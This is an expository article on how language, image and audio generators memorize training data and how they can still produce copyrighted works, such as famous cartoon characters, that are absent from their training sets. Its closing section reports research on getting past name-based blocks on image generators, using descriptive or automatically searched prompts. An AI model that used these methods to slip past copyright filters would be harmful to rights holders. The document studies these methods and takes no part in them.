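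1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01, this comes to 63% after 100 samples and 95% after about 300. That is a lot of sampling for one user, but a popular service may answer similar prompts millions of times.

Researchers can calculate p without drawing samples by feeding the model the passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. If the model samples from its full probability distribution, p = e^(−L), where L is the training loss on the passage given its opening. Training that lowers the loss on a passage therefore raises the chance of extracting it. A long copy is likely only if its tokens are very predictable. For a 50-token passage to reach even p = 0.001, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average.

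In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) applied this to *The Great Gatsby*, which has been in the public domain in the US since 2021. They gave Llama 1, an early language model from Meta, 50 tokens of the novel and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. For one passage, the probability was 0.143, or about one in seven, so 20 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one exact copy. The model's most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, so a test that checked only that continuation would have found no exact copy. When they counted every continuation they found within five token edits of the original, the probability rose to at least 0.716.

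They could extract far more of *Gatsby* from larger models. In the next generation, Llama 2, they extracted 240 passages from the version with 7 billion weights, 535 from the one with 13 billion and 4,324 from the one with 70 billion, almost two-fifths of the passages they tested. Meta's copy came from the pirated collection Books3, but a developer in the US could lawfully get the same novel elsewhere. Kandpal and colleagues' Common Pile includes books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain texts.

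### Separating memory from prediction

A model's output can match its training data without memorization, because a good model can also guess the end of a predictable sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, control for this by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, on passages from Wikipedia, which is openly licensed. They took 5,000 passages from entries written before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 controls from entries written afterwards.

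When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The controls implied that guessing alone would produce a match rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorization. When the model had to supply 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the controls. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, roughly 37 English words, as the usual minimum for a valid claim.

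The same comparison works with probabilities. A researcher decides how often the test may wrongly report memorization, say 0.1% of the time. With 5,000 controls, the threshold is the fifth-highest probability among them, and a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher. At this setting, after subtracting the expected false alarms, Cooper and colleagues estimate that OLMo 2 had memorized 2.64% of the 50-token endings. This is a lower bound because the test can miss passages stored in the weights.

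Researchers tested for memorization of whole books by comparing a novel in the training data with a later one by the same author. They had to correct the later novels for quotations from older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, was published after the model's cutoff but quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the training data. Even after such corrections, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the memorization test in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, but a user could extract only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts. For a passage at the highest threshold used for books, a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user sending a thousand queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of one copy. The test found practically no memorization of *Killer Instinct*. A book's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the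 model can recite it.

This method is harder to apply to public-domain corpora because new text by the same author is often unavailable. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so researchers have to use text by other authors, and anyone who reports that a model memorized Holmes should say how loose the comparison is. Controls are still useful, partly because models can complete some passages that developers removed from their training data.

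### Tests on models trained on licensed data

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the most thorough test so far of a model trained on a licensed corpus, in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They tested Comma, a seven-billion-weight model that Kandpal's team trained on the Common Pile, and OLMo 3, a 32-billion-weight model trained mostly on web text. For each kind of prompt, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the model's entire training corpus for matches. The table gives the share of outputs with an exact match of at least 50 tokens, leaving out loops in which the model repeats one phrase.

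| Prompt | Comma | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| An everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| An unseen sentence similar to the training data | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6% | 9.0% |

A model trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text thus copies long passages about as readily as one trained on the web, and slightly more readily for most kinds of prompt. Much of the copied text has little value. Among the long matches that Barmina and colleagues inspected in Comma's unprompted output, about half were licences and code, and many of the others were templated pages. When prompted with everyday sentences, Comma sometimes reproduced passages from the Bible. Comma and the web-trained model are both base models, and the further training that turns a model into a chatbot could raise or lower these rates.

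Comma may memorize more per item because its corpus is small. It has one weight for every 66 tokens of distinct training text, while OLMo 3 has one for about every 190. Comma also trained on two trillion tokens from a corpus of 464 billion, so it was trained on the average document more than four times. If these differences matter, their effect should appear in passages with few copies in the corpus. Barmina and colleagues gave the models the start of a training document and counted only matches with fewer than ten copies. The rate was 8.7% for Comma and 4.4% for OLMo 3, although OLMo 3 is the larger model.

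This supports the suspicion but does not settle it, because the two corpora differ in content. Almost half of Comma's outputs in that test looked like code, compared with 16% of OLMo 3's. Among outputs in ordinary language, regardless of the number of copies, 7.9% of Comma's and 6.3% of OLMo 3's had a long match, and the margins of error overlap.

Developers on a Danish project trained Comma on another 30 billion tokens to produce a new model, DFM Decoder. Two-thirds of those tokens came from Dynaword, an openly licensed Danish corpus of only about seven billion tokens, so the model went through the Danish text roughly three times. Given the start of a Danish document, it produced matches that averaged 22.8 tokens after the first stage of training and 25.4 after the last. This small increase is what one would expect if repeated passes deepen memorization.

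A more conclusive experiment would plant the same items at different frequencies. *SolidMark* (2025) describes training an image generator this way on 200,000 web pictures, some of them repeated 10, 100, 1,000 or 2,000 times. Nobody seems to have done this with a licensed corpus while varying its size.

The Danish model also shows how slowly further training erases what a model has memorized. When given the start of a Common Pile document, it still produced a long match from that corpus in 11.4% of its outputs, down from 13.6% for Comma. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set, doesn't remove protected books from a base model just because the new text is in the public domain. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that such fine-tuning could make a model reproduce memorized passages. Cooper rejects their figures for how much of each book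 the models reproduced, but accepts that fine-tuning can have this effect.

Meta trained its music generator, MusicGen, only on licensed recordings. In *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), its developers gave it the opening of a training track and checked whether the continuation matched the original completely or in at least 80% of its audio tokens. They found both complete and partial memorization, according to *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024).

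Two studies reached different conclusions about whether Stable Audio Open, which Stability AI trained on 486,492 Creative Commons recordings, reproduces its training data. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Audio Open*, generated clips from 11,000 training prompts and from the prompts of duplicated recordings, then listened to the clips closest to the training data. They found no copies, only similar versions of simple sounds such as a storm or a 1,000-hertz tone. Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, report that the model does replicate its training data. For 60 recordings they chose as the most likely to trigger memorization, the outputs had an average similarity of 0.69 to the originals, where 1 means identical. In one example, the output followed the original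 almost moment by moment.

That example is persuasive, but the average is weaker evidence. Messina and colleagues did not count copies or compare the outputs with similar recordings from outside the training set, and two recordings of rain will sound alike without any memorization. Their remedy steers the generator away from a training clip whenever its output gets too close. This cut the average similarity to 0.40, but it also lowered the score for how well outputs matched users' prompts from 0.32 to 0.14.

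*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested MixAudio, a commercial generator that produces instrumental parts from recordings the user supplies. Its developer, Neutune, trained it on music licensed for that purpose, and the system logs which recordings go into each output. In 994 searches for copied training music, listeners confirmed one reproduction of a recording whose owner was missing from the log. Most of the team work for Neutune, and the search can find only the kinds of copying its software recognises. Even so, the result suggests that a music model trained on licensed work need not copy often.

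### What the licence changes

GEMA, the German music society, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs without a licence in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. German law allows copying for automated analysis of text and data, but the court held that this exception does not cover lyrics stored in a model. It also found that the chatbot's answers infringed copyright and held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for them.

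In 2026, a court of first instance reached a similar result in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Kim and colleagues describe the judgment as not yet final. Cooper and Grimmelmann likewise argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under US copyright law. In November 2025, however, an English court found that Stable Diffusion stores no copies of its training pictures and is therefore not an infringing copy.

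GEMA would have had no copyright claim over the copy in the model or the copy in the answer if OpenAI had held a licence covering both. This is the main difference a licensed corpus makes to memorization. Public-domain works are safer still, since anyone may print a page of *The Great Gatsby* in the US, whether or not a model reproduced it from memory. For other works, what is allowed depends on the licence terms.

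The most common problem is attribution. Suppose a model outputs six paragraphs of a CC BY article without the author's name, and a user posts them online. The user has broken the attribution condition. Under the current version of the licence, their permission ends automatically, but it is restored if they correct the mistake within 30 days of discovering it. Until then, the post is an unlicensed copy, and the user needs another defence, such as fair use. It is less clear whether the developer is also in breach, because the condition applies to sharing with the public and a chatbot answers one person at a time. The Munich court, however, treated ChatGPT's answers as making the lyrics available to the public.

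Software licences raise the same problem. The MIT licence requires its notice to accompany any substantial portion of the code, and code is among the material Comma copies most often. Comma can also produce licence notices where they do not belong. Barmina and colleagues found that academic sentences often led the models they tested to reproduce an open-access licence notice from the training data. A reader could easily assume that such a notice applies to the text above it.

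Stability AI published the attributions for Stable Audio Open's training data along with the model. About 204,000 of the recordings are under CC BY, which requires credit, but a musician who gets a near copy of one of them still does not know which of the listed creators to credit. A developer could search the corpus for each output before showing it, then add the missing credit or block the output. The software that Barmina and colleagues wrote for their study found the source document for 357 of 360 test passages, but a similar search would not catch a paraphrase or a melody in a new key.

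If a negotiated licence allows a model to display summaries but not full articles, an answer that reproduces an article verbatim breaches the contract even though the training did not. If the licence also limits how long the developer may keep the data, the developer can delete every file on the agreed date and still have a model that can reproduce parts of them. If a memorized passage counts as a copy, as the Munich court held, deleting the files may not satisfy that limit.

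A copyright licence gives permission to copy a work but does not protect the personal data of the people it describes. Court decisions are in the public domain in the US, but they name victims, witnesses and people in debt. Even after a developer has replaced email addresses and phone numbers, a model can memorize a name together with the facts of a divorce. Developers can reduce that risk with differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any one document.

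## How models produce things their training data did not contain

A model cannot memorize a work that was never in its training data, but it may still produce something very similar. The usual mechanism is compositional generalization, in which a model combines parts or attributes it learned separately into something it never trained on. Developers want this ability, since a generator that could only repeat its training pictures would be of little use. But the same ability limits what they can achieve by leaving works out of the training data, because a protected work may consist largely of common parts.

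### Combining shape, colour and size

In a corpus of millions of pictures, it is hard to tell whether a combination is new. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, avoided this problem by training diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight combinations. In the basic version, the model saw only four: a large red circle and three shapes that each differed from it in one respect. The researchers then asked the model for the other four. They used a code for each attribute instead of a written caption, so misreading a caption could not affect the result.

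The model eventually drew all four missing combinations. It first learned to draw the shapes in its training data, then those that differed from a training example in one attribute, such as a small red triangle. It learned the small blue triangle last, which is two changes away from anything in the data. After four passes through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth pass it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour. It learned to use blue for the nearer combinations at about the twentieth pass, and for the small blue triangle at about the fortieth.

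That last ability appeared quite suddenly because it requires the model to get several attributes right at once. A picture of a small blue triangle, for example, must have the right shape, colour and size. If the model gets each attribute right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right in 0.5³ = 12.5% of its pictures. If it gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all three right in 0.9³, or about 73%. A model can therefore seem unable to produce a combination while it is making ordinary progress on each attribute.

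Okawa and colleagues also describe this with a toy model. Suppose a combination has n attributes and the model learns each of them with probability p at every training step. After t steps, the chance that it has learned them all is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With three attributes, the chance of success rises from 12.5% to 73% if training lasts a little over three times as long. Adding attributes delays success only slightly, because the training time needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attributes. If large models behave similarly, a developer who finds that an early version cannot draw some character should not assume that the finished model can't either, even if nobody adds a picture of that character to the corpus.

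The researchers also varied the number of examples of one combination between 0 and 300. Once the data contained about ten large blue circles, the model quickly learned to change an object's colour. It learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. In both cases it needed more examples to produce new combinations than to reproduce the ones in its data. The researchers suggest that a developer who wants to keep a concept out of a model may not have to find every instance, as long as the number left is below the threshold. That would help anyone trying to remove embedded works from millions of photographs. However, the threshold differed between colour and shape even in this simple experiment, which offers no way to calculate it for a concept such as a cartoon dog.

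Composition can also fail. In another version of the experiment, the only small object in the training data was a triangle, and when the researchers asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. Further training on the missing combinations either failed to fix the error or made the model forget what it had learned. A model apparently needs training data in which attributes vary separately before it can recombine them. If every white-gloved figure in a corpus is a butler, a request for a white-gloved mouse may well produce a butler. Similarly, Stable Diffusion could recolour lizards and goldfish but had trouble with pandas, and tended to change the lighting or background instead.

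The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using gender, smile and hair colour as the attributes, and found a similar order of learning with one exception. They warn against applying their results directly to large commercial models, which learn from captions and have far more attributes to separate.

### Pictures assembled from patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain how one family of image generators builds new pictures. Removing noise optimally would produce only copies of the training images, so they asked what keeps a real network from learning to do that.

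Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. This limits them in two ways. At each step, the network estimates a pixel only from the area around it, and it treats that area in much the same way wherever it lies in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible way to remove noise under these limits. For a pixel u in a picture with noise of size σ, the estimate is

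x̂(u) = Σ wₚ cₚ, with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖yᵤ − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here yᵤ is the patch of the noisy picture around u, p runs over every patch of the same size in every training picture, and cₚ is the colour at the centre of p. This is the formula that leads to memorization, with patches in place of whole pictures. As the noise falls, the area around each pixel comes to match one training patch, but areas far apart can match patches from different pictures. They call the result a patch mosaic.

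Suppose the training set contains two pictures, one all black and one all white. A generator that followed the optimal rule for whole pictures could produce only those two. If it instead followed the local rule, with patches of three by three pixels, it could produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the square around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, but a single black dot on white does not. The number of permitted patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture, so a model can produce a very large number of different pictures after training on only two.

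To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the results. For the better-predicted network on each dataset, the median r² was between about 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formula matched the network this closely without being trained, using only the training pictures and a patch size measured from the network.

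The formula also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. The patches are large early in the process and shrink to less than about five pixels across near the end. By then, one part of the picture cannot affect whether a sleeve forms in another, so the top can easily end up with the wrong number of sleeves.

The theory is weaker for the generators people commonly use. Most of these have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other, and many work on compressed images. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a network that had attention, the median r² fell to about 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the rule that only memorizes. In many cases, attention seemed to turn a muddled mosaic into a recognisable object, but they have no formula for how it does this.

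The theory explains how a model trained on a licensed corpus can do without any particular picture. The model builds the final details from pieces a few pixels across, and any large collection of photographs will contain edges, fur and sky. The layout of the picture forms earlier, from much larger patches, and a cartoon character is recognisable mostly by its layout. I would therefore be surprised if a purely convolutional model produced a distinctive character when its training pictures contained nothing laid out like it.

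### Leaving out one picture or one artist

If a generated picture draws a little on very many training pictures, removing any one of them should hardly change it. Dai and Gifford (2026) tested this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. Training a new model without each picture in turn would take far too much computation, so they built models from components that each learned from a different part of the data. To remove a picture, they switched off every component that had trained on it and generated again from the same noise. They then recorded the largest change that removing any one picture could cause.

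They did this with 24 models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures. The more pictures a model had trained on, the less it mattered whether they removed a single picture, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. The same trend appeared when they retrained 1,280 ordinary models on handwritten digits, leaving out one picture each time. In a version with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed exactly the same no matter which training picture was missing.

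An illustrator whose work is removed from a large corpus may therefore see no difference in most of what the model produces. This isn't necessarily unjust, because those outputs did not depend on that illustrator. But the experiment removed one source at a time, and a famous character appears in many sources. Leaving out one person's photographs of Snoopy toys has little effect if hundreds of other people took similar ones.

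The results also pose a problem for companies that want to pay owners according to how much their work influenced each output. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes estimating that influence by comparing patches of the output with patches of the training pictures, an idea partly inspired by Kamb and Ganguli's formula. But according to Dai and Gifford, attribution by resemblance becomes less reliable as the training set grows, and with enough data, the most similar training picture may have had no effect on the output.

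### Removing text and retraining

The most direct test of exclusion is to remove passages from a training set, retrain the model from scratch and see whether it still produces them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran this test on models with up to 2.8 billion weights in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They first trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether its most likely continuation exactly matched the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights produced an exact match for 151,598 sequences.

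They then deleted each of these 50-token sequences wherever it appeared and trained a new model on what was left. The new model still completed about 40% of them, or some 60,000. So they repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even a short run of tokens with a listed sequence. The table gives the results for models of the same size.

| Text removed | Share of all training text | Sequences still completed |
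|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing 20 tokens in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Stretches sharing 10 tokens in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing 5 tokens in a row | 31% | 1.1% |

Models of other sizes gave similar results, with 40% to 48% left after exact removal and 1% to 1.8% after the strictest filter. The strictest filter also deletes a great deal of text unrelated to the listed sequences, because even an ordinary phrase like "at the end of the" is about five tokens long. A developer would lose nearly a third of the corpus to get from 2.6% to 1.1%.

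Many of the surviving sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. One was a passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which appeared on other pages with a word split in two or a few words missing. An exact filter does not catch such copies, but a model can learn the passage from them. A sentence from the Constitution on the supremacy of federal law survived even the 20-token filter. Liu and colleagues searched for close variants of six randomly chosen surviving sequences and found some for all six. They did not check more because the search is slow.

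Other sequences came from templates. A genealogy website had a page for each surname, with the same sentences about the family's history on every page. After the researchers removed the page for one surname, the new model could still complete it by combining the sentences from the other pages with the surname from the prompt. This is a very simple kind of compositional generalization in text. The sequences that models could still complete after the strictest filtering were even simpler: the alphabet, the ten times table, and a list of US presidents with their dates. The researchers found no case where a model did anything more creative than adapt similar text or continue an obvious pattern.

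The 40% figure covers only sequences that the first model could already complete, so it is not the chance that a model will reproduce a novel after a developer removes it from the training data. Choosing sequences this way favours boilerplate and much-copied text. The researchers also took every sequence from the opening of a web page and tested endings of only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum for a claim of extraction.

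Cooper and colleagues object that a model that learned a passage from a slightly garbled copy effectively trained on that passage. They are right, which makes the result less mysterious. But a developer who deletes every exact copy of a poem and assumes that the poem is gone may still train a model that learns it from near-duplicates.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model that they retrained on 210 billion tokens. They took 1,000 sequences that the original model had memorized and replaced all the training text that contained an exact copy. The new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences according to the main text, or "above 60%" according to the supplement. Both figures are well above 40%. The rate is probably this high because much of the memorized text they found was software licences and other boilerplate,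 which exists in many slightly different versions. They did not try the stricter filters, so the figure of about 1% still comes only from the original study.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a person who has a text can design a dataset that teaches a model to reproduce it, even though no long run of the text appears in the data. An audit that searches a corpus for matching passages could therefore miss such a dataset. This method would not make a model reproduce a novel by accident, because the designer has to start from the novel.

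In an honestly built licensed corpus, the more realistic danger is that licensed texts quote unlicensed ones. A model can learn a modern novel's famous sentences from the lectures and wiki articles that quote them, but it cannot recover the chapters that nobody quoted.

### From a cartoon figure to a page of a novel

Probability also helps explain why models can assemble some things much more easily than others. Suppose a user describes a cartoon figure by ten attributes and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 35% of the pictures will have all ten right, so a few attempts should be enough to produce one.

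A page of a novel might have 300 tokens. Even if a model that had never seen the page gave every correct token a probability of one half, which is generous for original prose, the chance of producing the whole page would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. A user can't improve the odds much by describing the page, because a description precise enough to fix every word would more or less have to include the words. A model can therefore produce things it never trained on if they are short, follow a pattern or fit into a description, but to produce a long, distinctive text it needs the text itself or substantial fragments of it.

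Images of well-known designs lie between these two cases. They are closer to the cartoon figure than to the novel in that a picture can be recognisable without exactly matching an earlier one. A Minion is roughly a yellow capsule with goggles and blue overalls. A large licensed corpus will probably contain capsules, goggles and overalls, and a user who knows what a Minion looks like can ask for the combination.

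Other designs are harder to describe in words. Snoopy is recognisable by the shape of his head and the way the line is drawn. To get those right, a model probably needs pictures of Snoopy, either in its training data or through a user-added style adapter trained on a few drawings. A detailed painting, like a page of a novel, is even harder to specify in a sentence.

This ordering is difficult to check on existing models because their training data usually contains the famous designs, as CommonCanvas's contains Mickey Mouse and Spider-Man. A cleaner test would use characters designed after the corpus was complete. The researcher would describe each character to the model in words, then ask people who know the character whether they recognise it in the generated image.

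## Protected characters from a model trained on Creative Commons photographs

CommonCanvas is a fairly direct test of whether leaving out unlicensed pictures keeps famous characters out of a model's output. Its generator was trained only on Creative Commons pictures from Flickr, and anyone can download it. Two groups of researchers asked it for Mickey Mouse, and both got a recognisable image of him. They describe the cause differently, and whether a more careful developer could have prevented this depends on the cause.

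### The generated pictures

The earlier example comes from Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a critique of methods for removing the effect of particular training data from a model. They prompted CommonCanvas with "Mickey Mouse" and printed the result beside a training photograph that shows the character. They think a court could find the output substantially similar to Mickey Mouse.

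Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay later published more examples in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They used CommonCanvas-XL-C, a large version trained on the pictures licensed for commercial use. Its SpongeBob has the yellow skin, the two front teeth and the white shirt with a tie. They list the settings for each picture:

| Character | Prompt | Seed | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
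| SpongeBob | "SpongeBob SquarePants, full body, cheerful, white background" | 42 | 15 |
| SpongeBob | "SpongeBob SquarePants" | 2 | 10 |
| Spider-Man | "Spider Man solo" | 123 | 15 |
| Spider-Man | "Spider Man" | 15 | 20 |
| Mickey Mouse | "Mickey Mouse" | 123 | 10 |
| Mickey Mouse | "Mickey Mouse alone" | 123 | 10 |
| Darth Vader | "Darth Vader" | 42 | 10 |
| Darth Vader | "Darth Vader, full body, dramatic backlight, photo-realistic" | 1 | 10 |
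| Iron Man | "Iron Man" | 1 | 15 |
| Iron Man | "Iron-Man full body" | 5 | 17.5 |

The seed determines the random noise that the generator starts from. The guidance scale, g, determines how strongly the prompt steers the result. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε₊) and once with a "negative prompt" that lists things to avoid (ε₋). The program then combines the two estimates:

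ε = ε₋ + g(ε₊ − ε₋)

When g is 1, the model uses only the estimate based on the prompt. A larger g exaggerates the difference between the two estimates and pushes the picture further towards the prompt. The negative prompt here was "blurry, low quality, distorted, malformed, ugly", which doesn't refer to any character. The guidance scale was rather high. Gokaslan and colleagues used scales from 1 to 8 when they measured the image quality of comparable models, so someone using ordinary settings might get weaker likenesses.

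These are selected examples, and neither paper reports how often the model draws a character when asked. The seeds and scales vary from picture to picture, which suggests Alkhatib and colleagues tried several and kept the ones that worked. If CommonCanvas drew a recognisable SpongeBob once in 20 pictures, a person who tried 50 seeds would have a 92% chance of getting at least one.

### Where the likeness comes from

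Alkhatib and colleagues write that the training set contains no copyrighted imagery of these characters, and they present the outputs as evidence that a model can produce protected content it never trained on. If that were right, cleaning the corpus more carefully would not help. But their figures include a "dataset instance" of each character, and in an appendix they suggest that the model generalized from licensed pictures with some of the characters' features.

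Their claim makes sense only if "copyrighted imagery" means official artwork. The generator trains on a snapshot of a child hugging someone in a Mickey Mouse costume just as it would on any other picture of Mickey Mouse.

Bogen and colleagues say more explicitly that Mickey Mouse appears in the training data only in personal photographs, such as those people take at Disney World. They were well placed to know, because Cooper, a member of the team, also helped build CommonCanvas. The two papers therefore disagree much less about the facts than their wording suggests, and embedded works are enough to explain the Mickey Mouse outputs.

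That does not prove that embedded works are the cause, because CommonCanvas's web-trained text encoder could also supply information about characters. The encoder does not generate images, but it may convert "Darth Vader" into numbers close to those for a black helmet and a cape, which the image generator can learn to draw from ordinary photographs. The captioning program may also have contributed by writing characters' names into the captions.

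Composition can't fully explain the result when the prompt is only a name. The name "Darth Vader" doesn't describe a helmet, so the model must have learned what he looks like either from labelled depictions in the corpus or through a component trained on other data. Darth Vader is the most informative of the five examples because "Iron Man" and "Spider Man" give some indication of what to draw.

I suspect the model can produce these five characters mainly because its training photographs depict them. All five were popular as toys and costumes well before people took the photographs. But that popularity also made them common in the web pictures that the text encoder learned from, so these examples cannot show which source matters more.

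The personal photographs also matter in court because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, they gave the training process access to Mickey Mouse, and access is evidence of copying. A developer whose corpus contains such photographs therefore cannot honestly claim to have worked in a clean room, even if every photographer granted a valid licence.

### How to separate the causes

Prompting CommonCanvas for recent characters would help show, without retraining, whether it can draw a character that its training photographs do not depict. The Flickr collection was about a decade old when Gokaslan and colleagues published their paper in 2024, but the text encoder was trained on a much later copy of the web. The photographs therefore cannot include Bluey, the cartoon puppy whose television series began in 2018, but the encoder has probably learned the name. If CommonCanvas can draw Bluey and other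 recent characters by name, it does not need depictions of them in its training photographs. If it fails on most of them but can draw equally famous older characters, depictions are probably necessary.

A full experiment would remove the depictions and retrain. A researcher could choose 20 characters, search the corpus for every picture of them, and train four versions of the model:

| Pictures of the characters | Text encoder | What could connect a name to an appearance |
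|---|---|---|
| Kept | Trained on web pictures | Depictions, the encoder or both |
| Removed | Trained on web pictures | The encoder, or depictions that the search missed |
| Kept | Trained on text alone | Depictions, or written descriptions |
| Removed | Trained on text alone | Written descriptions, or depictions that the search missed |

If the characters appeared much less often in the second version's images, the depictions were important. If they stayed common there but disappeared in the fourth version's, the web-trained encoder was supplying their appearance. The researcher should also test each version with prompts that describe a character without naming it. A good likeness from the fourth version in response to these prompts would be strong evidence of composition.

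*Opt-In Art* (2024), a project to train an image generator on photographs that contain no art, used BERT, a suitable encoder because it is a language model trained only on text. The paper acknowledges that BERT may still contain written knowledge about art. BERT may also contain such knowledge about characters, for example that SpongeBob is yellow and wears square trousers.

Finding the depictions would be the hardest step. A caption search would miss the picture of Snoopy that the captioning program described as a black and white cartoon dog. *Opt-In Art* describes a two-stage filter that searched captions for keywords and then used software to score how closely each picture matched art-related terms. Before filtering, 315 of 10,000 pictures contained art, and afterwards 72 did. At that rate, a set of 10 million pictures would still include 72,000 that contain art.

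Looking for 20 known characters is easier than looking for all art, but it is harder to confirm that the search worked. If one photograph in 100,000 showed SpongeBob, CommonCanvas's 26 million commercially licensed pictures would include about 260 of him, but a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Okawa and colleagues found that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a concept, so a few missed pictures might not matter, but nobody knows that minimum for a cartoon character.

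The researcher would also have to train each version several times, because comparing single pictures would mean little. Bogen and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data can produce noticeably different pictures for the same prompt, partly because the order of the training examples is random.

The researcher would need about 200 pictures of each character from each version to distinguish a 20% rate from a 10% rate fairly reliably, and more if the training runs differ a lot. If 300 pictures contained no SpongeBob, the true rate would probably be below 1%. People who know the characters should judge the pictures without knowing which version produced them.

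The experiment does not need the whole corpus. Gokaslan and colleagues trained models on web collections of different sizes and found that a model trained on 10 million pictures scored about the same on automatic quality measures as one trained on 1.1 billion.

A company accused of copying might try a simpler version of this experiment by retraining its model without the plaintiff's pictures. If the character still appeared, the company could argue that the model created it independently. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies of the work, or works based on it, may remain in the data. This objection is especially strong for characters, since a model retrained without any of Disney's own pictures would still have trained on the holiday photographs.

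### Why a character is harder to exclude than a photograph

Software can find most copies of a photograph by looking for nearly identical files. But Snoopy appears on mugs and murals, as a plush toy and as a parade balloon, and the files showing him need not be similar. The legal scholar Matthew Sag called this the "Snoopy problem" in 2023. Copyright protects a character more abstractly than any single picture, so a model that learns what many pictures have in common may learn exactly the part that is protected.

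A little arithmetic makes this clearer. Treat each picture of Snoopy as the character's design, c, plus everything particular to that picture, eᵢ, such as the background and the lighting. The average of n pictures is

c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the particulars of n pictures are unrelated to each other and have a typical size σ, their average has a typical size of about σ/√n. With 100 pictures, it shrinks to a tenth of σ, while the design keeps its full strength. Neural networks don't literally average their training pictures, but they tend to retain what many examples share. One photographer's choices in an ordinary photograph fade among thousands of others, but every additional fan photograph of a character makes its design clearer. Removing duplicates to reduce memorization therefore does little to keep characters out.

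### Describing a character without naming it

A developer could block prompts that name a protected character, but users can still get some characters by describing them. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 popular characters, mainly on the image generator Playground v2.5. The model produced about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names, and about 48% when prompted with descriptions of around 60 words that left the names out.

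Much shorter prompts could work too. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. For each character, He and colleagues collected words that often appear with the name in the captions of LAION, the large web collection. Five of these words worked almost as well as the long description, and 20 worked better. A language model judged whether each picture showed the character and was right 82.5% of the time, so small differences between these results mean little.

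In an earlier study, *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Teoh and colleagues (2023) used software to search for innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce protected material. The software started with a prompt such as a film's title and identified the words that most influenced the picture. A language model then wrote new sentences around those words, and the software kept the sentences whose effect on the generator was closest to that of the original prompt.

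Zhang and colleagues tested six versions of Stable Diffusion, using each to make 100 pictures for each of 25 films, games and logos. About 70% of the pictures had some part that closely matched a protected element. The share was lower for the newest version, Stable Diffusion XL, but still above half.

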